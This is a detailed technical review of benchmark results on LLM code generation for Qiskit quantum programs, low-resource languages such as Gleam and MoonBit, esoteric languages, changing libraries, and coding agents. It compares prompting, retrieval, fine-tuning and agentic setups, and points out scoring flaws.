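Those researchers (Novo, Bastidas-Jossa and colleagues, *Revisiting Quantum Code Generation*, 2026) ran 15 general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on the 151 tasks in three ways. In the first, the model got only the task. In the second, it also got passages retrieved from Qiskit's documentation and source code. The third added execution feedback to the retrieval, so the model could repair a program that had failed. The table shows five of the models.

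| Model | Task only | With retrieval | With one repair | With up to five repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.4% | 46.4% | 58.9% | 65.6% |
| o3 | 53.6% | 57.0% | 69.5% | 79.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.6% | 60.3% | 73.5% | 81.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.9% | 64.2% | 74.2% | 75.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.9% | 70.9% | 80.8% | 85.4% |

Novo and colleagues used IBM's 2024 score of 46.5% for the specialised Granite model instead of running the model again. That score comes from the 101-task version of the benchmark, so the comparison is approximate, but GPT-5.2's lead of about 15 points is large enough to be convincing. The result shows that a much larger and newer model did better than an old fine-tuned one, but not what fine-tuning would add to a model from 2026.

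Retrieval raised the score by only 0.7 points on average across the 15 models, with individual changes ranging from −4.7 to +4.7 points. Results were best with four retrieved passages and got worse with 10 or more. Adding code from related Qiskit projects also lowered scores, apparently because it brought in irrelevant material. Five of the six OpenAI models gained, but Novo and colleagues had chosen the retrieval settings by testing OpenAI models on this benchmark, which may have favoured those models.

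The repair loop helped every model, but its scores are not comparable with those for a single attempt, because the error messages came from the benchmark's own tests and could reveal the required results. For example, one difficult task in the 2024 version is to write a function that extracts an encryption key from a quantum circuit, and the test checks that the key for one particular input is "11". Novo and colleagues write that the loop revealed no correct solutions, but an error message that included this check would reveal the required result.

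Repeated attempts also raise scores without any feedback. In a later audit, described below, models made five independent attempts at each task. IBM's specialised 14B model passed 53.8% of tasks on a single attempt and 72.2% when one success in five was enough. In Novo and colleagues' comparison, the specialised model had one attempt per task, while GPT-5.2 had up to six.

Part of the gain from the repair loop would carry over to real use, because anyone who runs a program sees errors such as a missing import or a misspelled function, and a coding agent can write its own tests. Novo and colleagues don't separate the gain due to these error messages from the gain due to failed tests, so the benefit for someone without ready-made tests is probably smaller than the table suggests. The loop also increased GPT-5.2's time on the whole benchmark from about 25 minutes with one attempt per task to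 about 99 minutes with up to five repairs.

### October 2026: the standard set is nearly solved

IBM has since published a hard version of the benchmark with the same 151 tasks. Its prompts describe each task in words but leave out the import line and the start of the function, so the model has to choose the right parts of Qiskit itself. IBM has also replaced its 2024 models, and the documentation for its *Qiskit Code Assistant* now recommends a 24-billion-parameter model built on Mistral Small, alongside a 14B model built on Qwen2.5-Coder and two 8B Granite models.

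In *Benchmarking the Quantum Leap*, Seefried, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) tested three of these against general models at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Each model answered every task five times, and pass@1 is the average over those answers. The ranges in brackets show the uncertainty in each score. They contain the middle 95% of results, rounded to whole numbers, from recalculating the score 10,000 times, each time on 151 tasks drawn at random from the set with repeats allowed.

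| Model | Standard set, % | Hard set, % |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98.7 (97–100) | 63.8 (56–71) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.6 (95–100) | 58.1 (51–65) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 70.7 (63–78) | 56.0 (49–63) |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B (open, general) | 95.1 (93–98) | 28.3 (22–35) |
| IBM's Mistral-based 24B | 67.2 (60–74) | 23.4 (18–30) |
| IBM's Qwen-based 14B | 53.8 (48–60) | 22.3 (17–28) |
| IBM's Granite 8B | 20.5 (16–26) | 11.4 (8–16) |

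On the standard set, the ranges for Claude Fable 5.1 and the Mistral-based model overlap almost completely, so these results give no reason to prefer either. On the hard set, the bottom of Claude's range is 19 points above the top of the Mistral-based model's. GPT-6 Astra is clearly ahead of the specialised models on both sets, but its lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro is too small to be sure of, even on the hard set. Cruz-Benito and Faro also found that frontier models averaged 26 points above open ones in the quantum exercises described earlier.

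The comparison with Muse-Glimmer-30B matters more to an organisation that has to run its own model. Muse-Glimmer-30B is not much larger than the Mistral-based model and has no specialised quantum training. It scored far higher on the standard set and about the same on the hard set, where the two models' ranges overlap. A newer general model of similar size therefore seems to have matched IBM's specialised model, at least on this benchmark.

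### Why the same model gets different scores

GPT-5 scored 60.3% in Novo and colleagues' test and 46.5% in the Oak Ridge audit. In the audit, 316 of its 755 answers contained no code, and all but one of those stopped at exactly 2,048 tokens, probably because the model had used all its tokens on reasoning before writing any code. About 80% of the answers that did contain code passed, although those were probably the easier tasks. On the hard set, more than half of its answers were empty, so its score of 24.1% is a poor basis for comparing it with the specialised models. Settings also affected its results in a separate comparison by Novo and colleagues, where it scored 45.0% with medium reasoning and 50.9% with low reasoning, both well below its main result.

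Gemma-3-4B, a small general model from Google, scored 65.2% on the standard set, close to Claude Fable 5.1. On the hard set it scored 0.1%, or one correct answer out of 755, although nearly all of its answers were valid Python. Seefried and colleagues interpret such drops as partly an effect of the prompt's format, since the hard version removes the supplied code as well as making the task harder. The tasks have been public since 2024, so Gemma may also have seen them in training, and the familiar opening lines may have helped it recall the solutions. The audit doesn't settle which explanation is right.

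On the standard set, when a task counted as solved if any of five answers passed, eight models solved between 69.5% and 72.2% of the tasks. They included Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemma-3-4B and two of IBM's specialised models. Three others, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Muse-Glimmer-30B, solved about 98%, and no model fell in between. Eight models of such different strength are unlikely to have reached the same limit through skill alone. The way the programs were run may have caused some models, but not others, to fail about three tasks in ten. If so, the near-tie between Claude Fable 5.1 and the Mistral-based model on the standard set is weak evidence of how capable either one is.

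This is a guess from the scores, but similar faults have turned up elsewhere. In *QSpark*, Kheiri, Aamir and colleagues (2025) ran the benchmark's reference solutions under a newer version of Qiskit, and only 134 of the 151 passed. In QuanBench, a different quantum benchmark, Seefried and colleagues found 17 tasks that no model had solved. The main recorded error in each was a failed import in the benchmark's own code. Some of QuanBench's tests also never ran, so a wrong program could pass.

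The largest scoring errors were in QuantumBenchEval, a new benchmark by Seefried and colleagues. It has 96 longer tasks on six topics, and no model could have seen them in training. On one topic, GPT-6 Astra at first scored 0% because the scoring program checked exact quantities that the prompts had never asked for. When the researchers removed those checks and rescored the same answers, it got 94.1%. The same kind of correction raised its score on another topic from 1.2% to 92.9%. These corrections don't affect the Qiskit HumanEval scores. Two of IBM's specialised models, the 8B and the 14B, scored zero on all five topics that the benchmark scores by running tests. Seefried and colleagues think this happened more because the models failed to produce complete answers in the required structure than because they lacked quantum knowledge.

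IBM scored the Mistral-based model at 47.0% on the standard set and 32.5% on the hard set, while Oak Ridge scored it at 67.2% and 23.4%. IBM ran each model with the system prompt designed for it, while Oak Ridge used one prompt template for all of them. This may explain why IBM's hard score is higher, but it doesn't explain why its standard score is lower. The main conclusion holds with either hard score, since GPT-6 Astra scored 63.8% on that set, more than 30 points above both.

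### What later specialised training added

The table shows four models before and after specialised training. All the scores come from the teams that trained them.

| Model | Standard set, before and after | Hard set, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Granite-20B (2024, 101 tasks) | 20.8% → 46.5% | not available |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B (best of five versions) | 39.7% → 50.3% | 18.5% → 28.5% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 32.5% → 47.0% | 12.6% → 32.5% |
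| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B (QSpark) | not reported → 56.3% | not available |

*Quantum Verifiable Rewards for Post-Training Qiskit Code Assistant* (Dupuis, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) reports the Qwen 14B results. The IBM team first used LoRA to continue pre-training the model on about 82 million tokens of Qiskit code, documentation and synthetic problems, then merged its weights with those of the instruct version. Together, these steps raised the standard score from 39.7% to 45.0% and the hard score from 18.5% to 22.5%.

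Next, they trained the model on feedback from running its code. They generated programming problems with tests, had a model write 16 programs for each problem, and ran the programs on a simulator for most problems and on a quantum computer for the rest. One method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), used about 4,900 pairs of one passing and one failing program, and trained the model to make the passing program more likely relative to the failing one. They paired each passing program with the most similar failing one, so that the model would learn the small differences that make code fail. DPO raised the standard score to 50.3% and the hard score to 26.5%.

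The other method was GRPO, the form of reinforcement fine-tuning described earlier. The main reward was the share of tests that a program passed, and a much smaller reward encouraged the model to reason first and put its answer in the right format. Using GRPO after DPO raised the hard score further, to 28.5%, but lowered the standard score to 45.7%. The team thinks the model learned through trial and error which modules to import, which matters most on the hard set.

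The team trained one version on about 10,000 problems with explanations of the underlying quantum physics, written by a larger model. This did not improve its scores, which were 44.4% and 22.5% afterward. The model gave more background in its answers but made more coding errors.

The differences between these versions are small and the team picked the best from several, so the best scores probably overstate the method's benefit a little. Training raised scores by about 10 points on each set, or 15 to 16 tasks, which brought a 14B model roughly level with Qwen3-Coder-480B, a general open model with more than 30 times as many parameters. The larger model passed two more tasks on the standard set and four fewer on the hard one. The team did not compare the trained model with proprietary models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

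IBM's later models improved on the hard set but hardly at all on the standard one. By IBM's own figures, its 8B Granite model from November 2024 scored 44.4% on the standard set and 17.9% on the hard set. The Qwen-based model of June 2025 scored 49.0% and 25.2%, and the newer Mistral-based one scored 47.0% and 32.5%. The base models changed too, so it's unclear from these figures how much of the improvement came from better training.

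The QSpark result in the table is harder to interpret. Kheiri and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on 522 Qiskit tasks they extracted from public code. One version learned from pairs of better and worse programs through ORPO, a method similar to DPO, and scored 56.3%. Another used GRPO and scored 49.0%. The researchers describe the first as nearly 10 points better than IBM's specialised 8B model, but they calculated their own models' scores over 151 tasks and IBM's over 101. They also did not report a score for the 32B model before training. IBM's untrained 14B model from the same family scored 39.7%, and a larger one would probably have scored higher, so training may have added much less than the comparison with IBM's 8B model suggests.

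None of these studies compares a trained model with the same model given a good prompt. Appel (2026) made that comparison in *When Does Fine-Tuning Beat Prompting for Qiskit-to-CUDA-Q Translation?* for a related task, translating Qiskit programs into CUDA-Q, Nvidia's library for quantum computing. With no examples in the prompt, the small models she tested wrote no working CUDA-Q programs. With four examples, a 7B Qwen model translated 82.8% of 640 programs correctly, and LoRA training raised this to 92.0%. For a 4B Nvidia model, training and prompting performed about equally, at 83.9% and 83.1%. A conventional program of about 50 lines, which runs the Qiskit code and converts the resulting circuit, translated all 640. It also translated 27 programs from a real collection of quantum benchmarks, on which every language model she tested scored zero.

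## Can a prompt teach a model a programming language or library it has hardly seen?

A prompt can often teach a model enough of an unfamiliar programming language to write short, simple functions, but rarely enough to write difficult ones. In the most thorough comparison, which covers two young languages, Gleam and MoonBit, training a 32B model worked better than prompting it, and further pre-training on raw code worked better than fine-tuning on solved examples. Newer reasoning models did very badly in several deliberately strange languages, even with the documentation in their prompts, though there is reason to doubt the exact scores. The evidence for unfamiliar Python libraries is thinner, and the results depend on the model and on how researchers score the code.

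### Two languages with almost no public code

Qiskit code is scarce, but it is still Python, and every recent model has seen some of it. Some companies have their own programming languages, with no public code at all. Outsiders can't easily run experiments on those, so Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026), in *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, used two new general-purpose languages, Gleam and MoonBit, as substitutes. Gleam reached version 1.0 in March 2024, and MoonBit's compiler came out in December 2024. In July 2025, GitHub had about 2,900 Gleam projects and 400 MoonBit projects, compared with 21.5 million in Python.

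The researchers translated programming tasks into both languages: 154 from HumanEval, 355 from MBPP (another set of short Python exercises) and 227 hard ones from the multilingual collection McEval. Each prompt describes a function and gives its first line, and the score is pass@1, averaged over ten runs. ChatGPT drafted the translations, but its drafts of the tests needed major corrections because it was so weak in both languages. Gleam's creator checked 50 of the finished tasks and found no major problems.

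They first ran four instruct models with no help beyond the task. The table shows the results on the hard set, with Racket as an example of a language that has limited public code.

| Model | Python | Java | Racket | Gleam | MoonBit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.7% | 59.3% | 32.3% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| o3-mini | 88.9% | 86.4% | 52.1% | 0.2% | 1.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 70.6% | 72.6% | 33.0% | 0.4% | 0.9% |
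| Qwen 3 32B | 70.0% | 64.7% | 28.2% | 0.4% | 0.9% |

The models passed between 5% and 20% of the Gleam and MoonBit tasks on the easier sets, but some of those tasks need almost no knowledge of the language. For example, one asks for the volume of a cube, and the code for side × side × side looks the same in many languages.

Most failures were syntax errors, which accounted for about two-thirds of GPT-4o's failures and up to 90% of o3-mini's, compared with under 10% in most of the better-known languages. Gu, Jain and colleagues (2025) explain in *Challenges and Paths Towards AI for Software Engineering* that such errors arise when models fill gaps in their knowledge with constructs from languages they know better. When they asked Gemma 3 27B for a program in Triton, a little-used language for graphics processors, it read array elements with square brackets, which Triton doesn't allow. OpenAI's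 o1 and o3 avoided the mistake, so a stronger model sometimes solves the problem without help.

How well a model writes in a language depends on more than the amount of public code. Three of the four models did better in Lua than in R on every set of tasks, although R has almost twice as many projects on GitHub. Giagnorio and colleagues suggest that the models did better in Lua because it resembles Python.

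### What prompting and training added

The researchers then tried four remedies:

- Five solved examples in the prompt. For each task, a search program found the five most similar functions among those they had collected for fine-tuning.
- Retrieved documentation. GPT-4o mini wrote a plan for the task and turned each step into a search query, such as "How to sort a list?". It then summarised the best five passages for each query, and the summaries went into the prompt.
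- Fine-tuning. They used LoRA to train instruct models on functions with written descriptions, 13,534 in Gleam (3.6 million tokens) and 2,444 in MoonBit (0.5 million).
- Further pre-training. They used LoRA to train base models on whole code files and the official documentation, 28.3 million tokens for Gleam and 13.7 million for MoonBit.

To keep the answers out of the training data, they removed files containing a function with the same name as one in the tests. They also inspected any file that shared eight consecutive tokens with a task.

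Examples worked slightly better than documentation. They reduced syntax errors by about 15%, compared with 9% for documentation, perhaps because code shows grammar more directly than prose does. The benefit varied by language. In Gleam, five examples doubled GPT-4o's HumanEval score from 7.6% to 15.5%, but raised its score on the hard set only from 1.0% to 1.2%. In MoonBit, five examples raised o3-mini's score from 7.3% to 39% on HumanEval and from 1.1% to 12% on the hard set. The researchers suggest that MoonBit may have benefited more because it had less public code, so the models had more to gain, and because its designers meant it to be easy for language models to use.

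Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B is the only model family on which the researchers tested every remedy. The table includes two that have not yet been described. One is prompting with a short manual of the language, and the other is a further step, the weight difference, which the next paragraphs explain.

| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | Gleam, HumanEval | Gleam, hard set | MoonBit, HumanEval | MoonBit, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
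| Instruct model, task only | 6.5% | 0.4% | 11.0% | 0.9% |
| Instruct model, language manual in the prompt | 15.6% | 1.8% | 32.5% | 6.6% |
| Instruct model, fine-tuned | 24.7% | 3.0% | 34.7% | 10.9% |
| Base model, further pre-trained | 33.0% | 12.5% | 41.6% | 25.9% |
| Same, with the weight difference added | 56.2% | 26.1% | 50.7% | 32.6% |

To test how far prompting could go, the researchers picked out the parts of the documentation that the benchmark tasks needed, had GPT-4.1 condense them into the manual, and checked the result by hand. Writing such a well-targeted manual requires knowing the test questions, so the model's score with it is roughly the highest it could get from a prompt. In MoonBit, prompting with the manual nearly matched fine-tuning on the easier tasks but fell well short of further pre-training on the hard ones.

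That upper limit applies to one 32B model from 2024. A stronger model might learn much more from the same manual or from the full Gleam documentation, but Giagnorio and colleagues tested neither. The full documentation is about 100,000 tokens, which would fit in the context window of many recent models.

Some prompted models beat a different model that had been fine-tuned. With five examples, o3-mini scored 39% and 46% on MoonBit's two easier sets, slightly ahead of the fine-tuned Qwen 3 32B, which scored 34.8% and 41.9%. On the hard set, Qwen led by about one point. In Gleam, the fine-tuned Qwen beat the best prompted model, GPT-4o, on all three sets. OpenAI has since released newer models that supersede both GPT-4o and o3-mini, so the study doesn't show whether a fine-tuned 32B model would still beat the best model a company can rent. It is much better evidence of what training adds to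 a model that a company runs itself.

Further pre-training beat fine-tuning by a wide margin, and Giagnorio and colleagues attribute this to the amount of data. Each fine-tuning example needs a function with a usable description, which excludes most existing code, while further pre-training can use all of it. The explanation is plausible, but the two methods also started from different models, one instruct and one base, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data. More data didn't always lead to better results, either. Gleam had twice as many pre-training tokens as MoonBit, but the scores on its hard set were lower.

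### Adding instruction-following back in

A base model given further pre-training still doesn't reliably follow instructions. Starting from the instruct model doesn't solve this, because more next-word training tends to erode its ability to follow instructions. One could in principle repeat the developer's instruction training on the new model, but that is expensive, and developers seldom publish the data.

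Giagnorio and colleagues got around the problem with subtraction and addition, a method they took from research on ordinary language tasks. Let W be the weights of the base model, I the weights of the developer's instruct model, and F the weights of the base model after further pre-training on Gleam. All three have the same size and layout, so each weight in one corresponds to a weight in the others. Instruction training changed the base model by I − W. Adding that change to the Gleam model gives a new model N:

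N = F + (I − W)

Suppose one weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.58 in the instruct model and 0.47 in the Gleam model. Instruction training raised it by 0.08, so the new model's weight is 0.47 + 0.08 = 0.55. A CPU can do this for every weight without further training.

Because the further pre-training used LoRA, the formula can be simplified. In LoRA's notation, F = W + (α/r)BA, and substituting this into the formula cancels W:

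N = I + (α/r)BA

In effect, the team trained the Gleam adapter on the base model, where next-word training does no harm to instruction-following, and then attached it to the instruct model to create the new model.

This isn't guaranteed to work, because a network's output isn't a simple sum of the effects of its weights, and two changes that each help can interfere when combined. Scores rose in 11 of the 12 combinations of model, language and task set and stayed level in the other, which suggests the changes didn't interfere much. On the hard set, the average score across two models and two languages was about 15% after further pre-training and just above 25% after adding the difference. Some of that gain probably came from overcoming the base models' difficulty in responding to the prompts at all, rather than from new knowledge of Gleam or MoonBit.

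The method also worked on the much smaller Qwen 3 8B. After further pre-training and the weight difference, it passed 51.9% of the Gleam tasks in HumanEval, compared with 23.6% for the fine-tuned Qwen 3 32B. The 8B instruct model is a reasoning model, so the difference brought some reasoning with it. In MoonBit, the 8B model solved more tasks overall, but its syntax errors rose from 545 to 1,863. The researchers think a small model has too little capacity to hold both abilities well.

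These scores are still low. The best model got 32.6% on MoonBit's hard set, about what the same family scores in Racket with no help (33.0%) and less than half its score in Python. Every task was also a single function with its first line supplied, which is much easier than working on a real project. Giagnorio and colleagues suggest using software to block any token that would break the language's grammar, but they didn't test this. It would remove syntax errors, but it couldn't teach the model which library functions exist or what they do.

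A similar recipe added only about five points to the score of IBM's 14B Qiskit model, probably because that model already knew some Qiskit.

### Newer models in deliberately strange languages

The models in the Gleam and MoonBit study are old, and newer ones might learn more from a prompt. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested five more recent models, including GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on esoteric languages, which people invent as jokes or puzzles. Brainfuck has eight commands, each a single character. A Befunge-98 program is a grid that execution can cross in four directions. Whitespace uses only spaces, tabs and line breaks. Unlambda builds everything from a few basic functions, and a Shakespeare program is written as the script of a play.

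The benchmark has 80 problems, 20 at each of four levels of difficulty, and a program must pass six tests to count as correct. Every prompt included about 80 to 140 lines of documentation with short worked examples. The strongest models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript. The table shows the best score by any of the five models in each esoteric language. In the last column, the models had up to five rounds of execution feedback.

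| Language | Tagged projects on GitHub | Documentation only | Plus three solved examples | Documentation plus execution feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 2.5% | 3.8% | 6.2% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 6.2% | 8.8% | 11.2% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 0% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% | 1.2% | 2.5% |

No model solved anything above the easiest level. GPT-5.4 scored highest, solving nine of 80 problems (11.2%). Letting the models try each problem eight times, with documentation only, hardly helped. In Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, most programs failed before running. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, they usually ran but gave the wrong answer, so the models had picked up the grammar without learning how to build an algorithm from it.

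Sharma and Chopra report that three solved examples added 0.8 percentage points on average, which is not statistically significant. Averaging the scores they list for each model and language gives a smaller gain, about 0.3 points.

Sharma and Chopra write that the three examples in the prompt don't reveal solutions to test problems, but their appendix lists those examples as problems from the test set, such as printing "Hello World" and adding two integers. A model that copied all three solutions would score 3.8% in every language, but the actual average was about 1.5%. In Brainfuck, GPT-5.4 solved two problems, even though its prompt supposedly contained the answers to three. Either the appendix is wrong about the examples, or something besides ignorance of the languages lowered the scores.

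The most obvious thing to check is how the test software handled the models' output, especially in Whitespace, where trimming blank characters could destroy a correct program. Sharma and Chopra checked that the models' tokenisers can reproduce a working Whitespace program. They also found that models often wrote visible text despite instructions not to, which is a real failure by the models. But these checks don't cover every step between the model and the interpreter.

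Even if the scores are right, their cause is unclear. Sharma and Chopra argue that the main cause is scarce training data, since AI systems can solve olympiad mathematics, which is surely harder than the benchmark's problems. But the olympiad results show only that models can solve hard problems in familiar notation. Adding two integers takes one line of Python, but in Brainfuck, input arrives one character at a time and a memory cell holds only numbers from 0 to 255, so a program that adds 999 and 1, as one test requires, must itself convert the digits and carry between them. The ranking of the languages doesn't fit the argument well either, because models did best in Befunge-98, which has fewer tagged projects than Whitespace, in which they solved no problems. Sharma and Chopra accept that proving the cause would require inventing a language of matched difficulty and controlling how much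 of it a model sees in training.

Gleam and MoonBit are better guides to how models would handle a company's private language, because they resemble languages that models already know. Prompts also work better when a language resembles familiar ones. Sharma and Chopra cite an earlier study in which examples raised accuracy in Pyth, a compressed language derived from Python, from 16.7% to 30.8%. Their own tests did not let the models write helper programs or run experiments, as a coding agent could.

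### Unfamiliar libraries in a familiar language

A new library should be easier to teach than a new language, since the model can already write the language and has to learn only the library's names and conventions. Freire and colleagues compared prompting with LoRA on general Python, scikit-learn (a machine-learning library) and OpenCV (an image-processing library), using the GPT-4o exercises and the two very small models described earlier. The prompts contained three examples, either fixed or retrieved for each task.

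| Model and method | Python (164 tasks) | scikit-learn (152 tasks) | OpenCV (10 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder 1B, task only | 16.0% | 13.2% | 0% |
| With fixed examples | 14.6% | 3.9% | 10% |
| With retrieved examples | 14.0% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Fine-tuned | 18.3% | 20.4% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, task only | 30.5% | 32.9% | 20% |
| With fixed examples | 39.0% | 28.9% | 0% |
| With retrieved examples | 39.6% | 29.6% | 20% |
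| Fine-tuned | 38.4% | 33.9% | 50% |

In general Python, DeepSeek-Coder gained about as much from three examples as from training. In scikit-learn, examples made both models worse, and StarCoder failed more than half of the tasks it could do without them. Yet its code became more similar to the reference solutions, with a similarity score that rose from 62.8 to 74.5 when the examples were retrieved. Similarity to good code can therefore be a misleading measure of library code. Freire and colleagues think the examples led the models to add operations that the task didn't need.

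Fine-tuning gave the best scikit-learn scores for both models, but DeepSeek-Coder's one-point gain amounts to only one or two tasks. The dramatic OpenCV figures mean little because each task is worth ten points. The study does not include a larger model for comparison, and a recent general model has probably already seen a lot of scikit-learn.

PyChrono, a more specialised library, better represents the problem that many engineering teams face. It is a Python interface to Chrono, a program that simulates physical systems such as vehicles and robots. It has about 18,000 functions, variables and other named parts, and its developers have renamed many of them over the years. *ChronoLLM* (Wang, Negrut and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of getting models to write PyChrono simulations: using them unchanged, putting documentation and code examples in the prompt, and fine-tuning them on PyChrono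 material. Some of the researchers also develop Chrono.

When asked for a double pendulum, the ordinary GPT-4o mini mixed old and new names for the same things and called functions that don't exist. The fine-tuned version wrote a program that ran without errors. Training can also be cheap once the data exists. Fine-tuning another small model, GPT-4.1 mini, through OpenAI's service took about 20 minutes and cost about $3.

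The wider comparison is harder to interpret because a judge, another language model, scores each program out of 100, and the ranking depends on what the judge is given to compare the program with.

| Model | Judge has documentation and a reference program: as it came / prompted / fine-tuned | Judge has documentation only: as it came / prompted / fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 41.8 / 41.2 / 68.0 | 43.2 / 47.1 / 38.0 |
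| Llama 3.3 70B | 41.1 / 40.1 / 43.1 | 41.9 / 48.6 / 38.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.8 / 39.1 / 38.8 | 34.9 / 37.2 / 34.6 |

With a reference program available, fine-tuning helped GPT-4o mini greatly and the Llama models hardly at all. With only the documentation, prompting worked best for all three models and fine-tuning worst. One explanation is that fine-tuning taught GPT-4o mini to write programs very like the reference ones. Its text overlap with them rose from 0.72 to 0.96 on a scale of 0 to 1, which is close to copying. The test scripts may have been very similar to the training scripts, or identical in places. Wang and colleagues say that their two demonstration tasks resemble the training data, and argue that this doesn't matter to users who only want a working starting point. But the resemblance makes it harder to judge how the model would handle a new kind of simulation.

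Similarity scores and judge scores don't directly test whether a program works. The researchers report elsewhere that their judge's scores track pass@1-style test results better than similarity measures do, but the tables comparing prompting with training don't include results from running the code. A team could reasonably expect fine-tuning to fix old names and invented functions in familiar kinds of script, but this evidence doesn't establish that it beats a good prompt on unfamiliar ones.

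### Libraries that keep changing

As with Qiskit, much of the public PyChrono code is out of date. The command "Set_G_acc", for instance, became "SetGravitationalAcceleration". Wang and colleagues warn that a model fine-tuned on current code can still use outdated names.

*LibEvoBench* (2026) measures the effect by testing GPT-5.1 and other models on library functions that changed between releases and on ones that did not. For older releases, the models did nearly as well on the changed functions as on the stable ones. The gap widened towards the most recent releases, as one would expect if the models had seen little code that used those releases.

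The benchmark also tested two kinds of hint. Describing the function that the code needed raised every model's score by 10 to 20 points. Adding the library's version number changed the models' answers but didn't make them more accurate, because the models lacked information about what had changed in that version. Writing "use the latest release" in a prompt is therefore unlikely to help much. Including the function's current definition should help more, if a person or search program can find the right one. That isn't easy, since retrieval from Qiskit's documentation added less than a point on average in the tests by Novo and colleagues.

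Models also have to work out which version of a language or library a project uses. Gu and colleagues note that a configuration file or comment may state the version, but sometimes the only evidence is which functions the code calls. Models can get the version wrong even when the prompt names it. When the researchers asked o3-mini for a proof in Lean 4, the current version of a language for computer-checked mathematics, it wrote in the mostly incompatible syntax of Lean 3. They suspect this happened because models had trained on far more Lean 3 code.

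Running the code is the natural way to check for such mistakes, and *GitChameleon 2.0* (2025) does this for Python libraries. Each problem specifies a library version, and hidden tests check whether the model's program works with it. Visible tests let the model debug its program first, so researchers can compare a single answer with retrieval, repeated repair and commercial coding assistants on the same problems.

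Tests of this kind can still miss outdated code, because library developers usually mark an old function as deprecated and leave it working for a while before they remove it. *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026) scores programs once with deprecated functions accepted and once with them rejected. One adapted model passed 74.4% of problems when they were accepted and scored 29.3 points lower when they were rejected, while another's score fell by only 4.9 points. Unless tests treat deprecation warnings as errors, a model can pass all of them with code that breaks at the next upgrade.

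## Can a coding agent learn an unfamiliar language without further training?

The strongest coding agents can write short programs in languages they have hardly seen, without further training, as long as they can run code while they work. GPT-5.4 solved at most about 11% of the problems in any of the esoteric languages tested when it had only prompts and error messages, but it solved nearly all of them in four of those languages when it worked as an agent. Weaker agents failed most of the problems, though some did far better once researchers gave them a small library of helper code. Agents have done less well with large, real software frameworks, and even the studies closest to a direct comparison don't settle whether agents or fine-tuned small models are better.

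### Six agents and four strange languages

*Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) tested six agents on the 80 EsoLang-Bench problems in Brainfuck, Befunge-98, Whitespace and Shakespeare. Three Claude models ran in Anthropic's Claude Code, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini ran in OpenAI's Codex, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 ran in OpenCode.

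Each agent worked through the 80 problems of a language in one session, from easy to hard. Its instructions included a short reference card for the language, with common patterns and pitfalls. The agent could run programs on its own test inputs without limit. For each problem, it could submit a program to six hidden tests up to three times. After each submission it saw how many tests had passed, but not their inputs or expected outputs. A problem counted as solved only if one submission passed all six. Files stayed in place between problems, so the agent could reuse its earlier code.

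| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, highest reasoning setting | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.8% | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 87.5% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 86.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 70.0% | 80.0% | 15.0% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8% | 21.3% | 13.8% | 6.3% | 32.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3% | 7.5% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 24.7% |
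| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3% | 2.5% | 6.3% | 5.0% | 11.3% |

Over three separate sessions, no agent's total in any language varied by more than two problems. Running Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in OpenCode instead of their makers' software lowered their scores by only one or two problems per language, so the large gaps in the table probably come mostly from the models.

These gaps were hard to predict from ordinary coding benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, which uses real software problems, the same six agents scored within 6.6 points of one another. Kimi K2.5 scored 76.8% and Opus 4.6 scored 79.6%.

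The tests were hidden during the sessions, but Sharma and Chopra had already published them with the original benchmark, so a model could have been trained on them. Memorisation is unlikely to explain the high scores, though, because the generated programs that Sharma and colleagues reproduce do general arithmetic instead of printing stored answers.

### Why the same model solved almost nothing without tools

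In the original benchmark, GPT-5.4 at the same reasoning setting had solved very little in these four languages, even with five rounds of error messages. The problems and tests were the same in both studies, but the working conditions differed in several ways:

- Without an agent, the model had to reply with a finished program in the target language. The agent could write and run programs in any language.
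- Without an agent, the model got at most five rounds of feedback, though each one compared its output with the expected output. The agent never saw the expected outputs of the hidden tests, but it could run as many experiments of its own as it wanted.
- Without an agent, the model started every problem from nothing. The agent kept its files, notes and working code.
- Without an agent, each reply could be at most 32,000 tokens long. The agent had the same limit on each turn but could take many turns.

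The token limit may have mattered a lot at the highest reasoning setting, since GPT-5 seems to have run out of tokens before writing any code in the Oak Ridge quantum tests. Neither study of esoteric languages checked for this problem.

Working conditions mattered most clearly in Whitespace, where every model scored 0% without an agent and five of the six agents scored above 80%. Whitespace programs contain only spaces, tabs and line breaks, which are awkward to write as text but easy to print with a short script. Before its first Whitespace problem, Opus 4.6 wrote an 84-line Python program that turned readable commands such as "push" and "add" into the right invisible characters. The zeros without an agent therefore probably reflect the difficulty of writing out the characters more than ignorance of the language.

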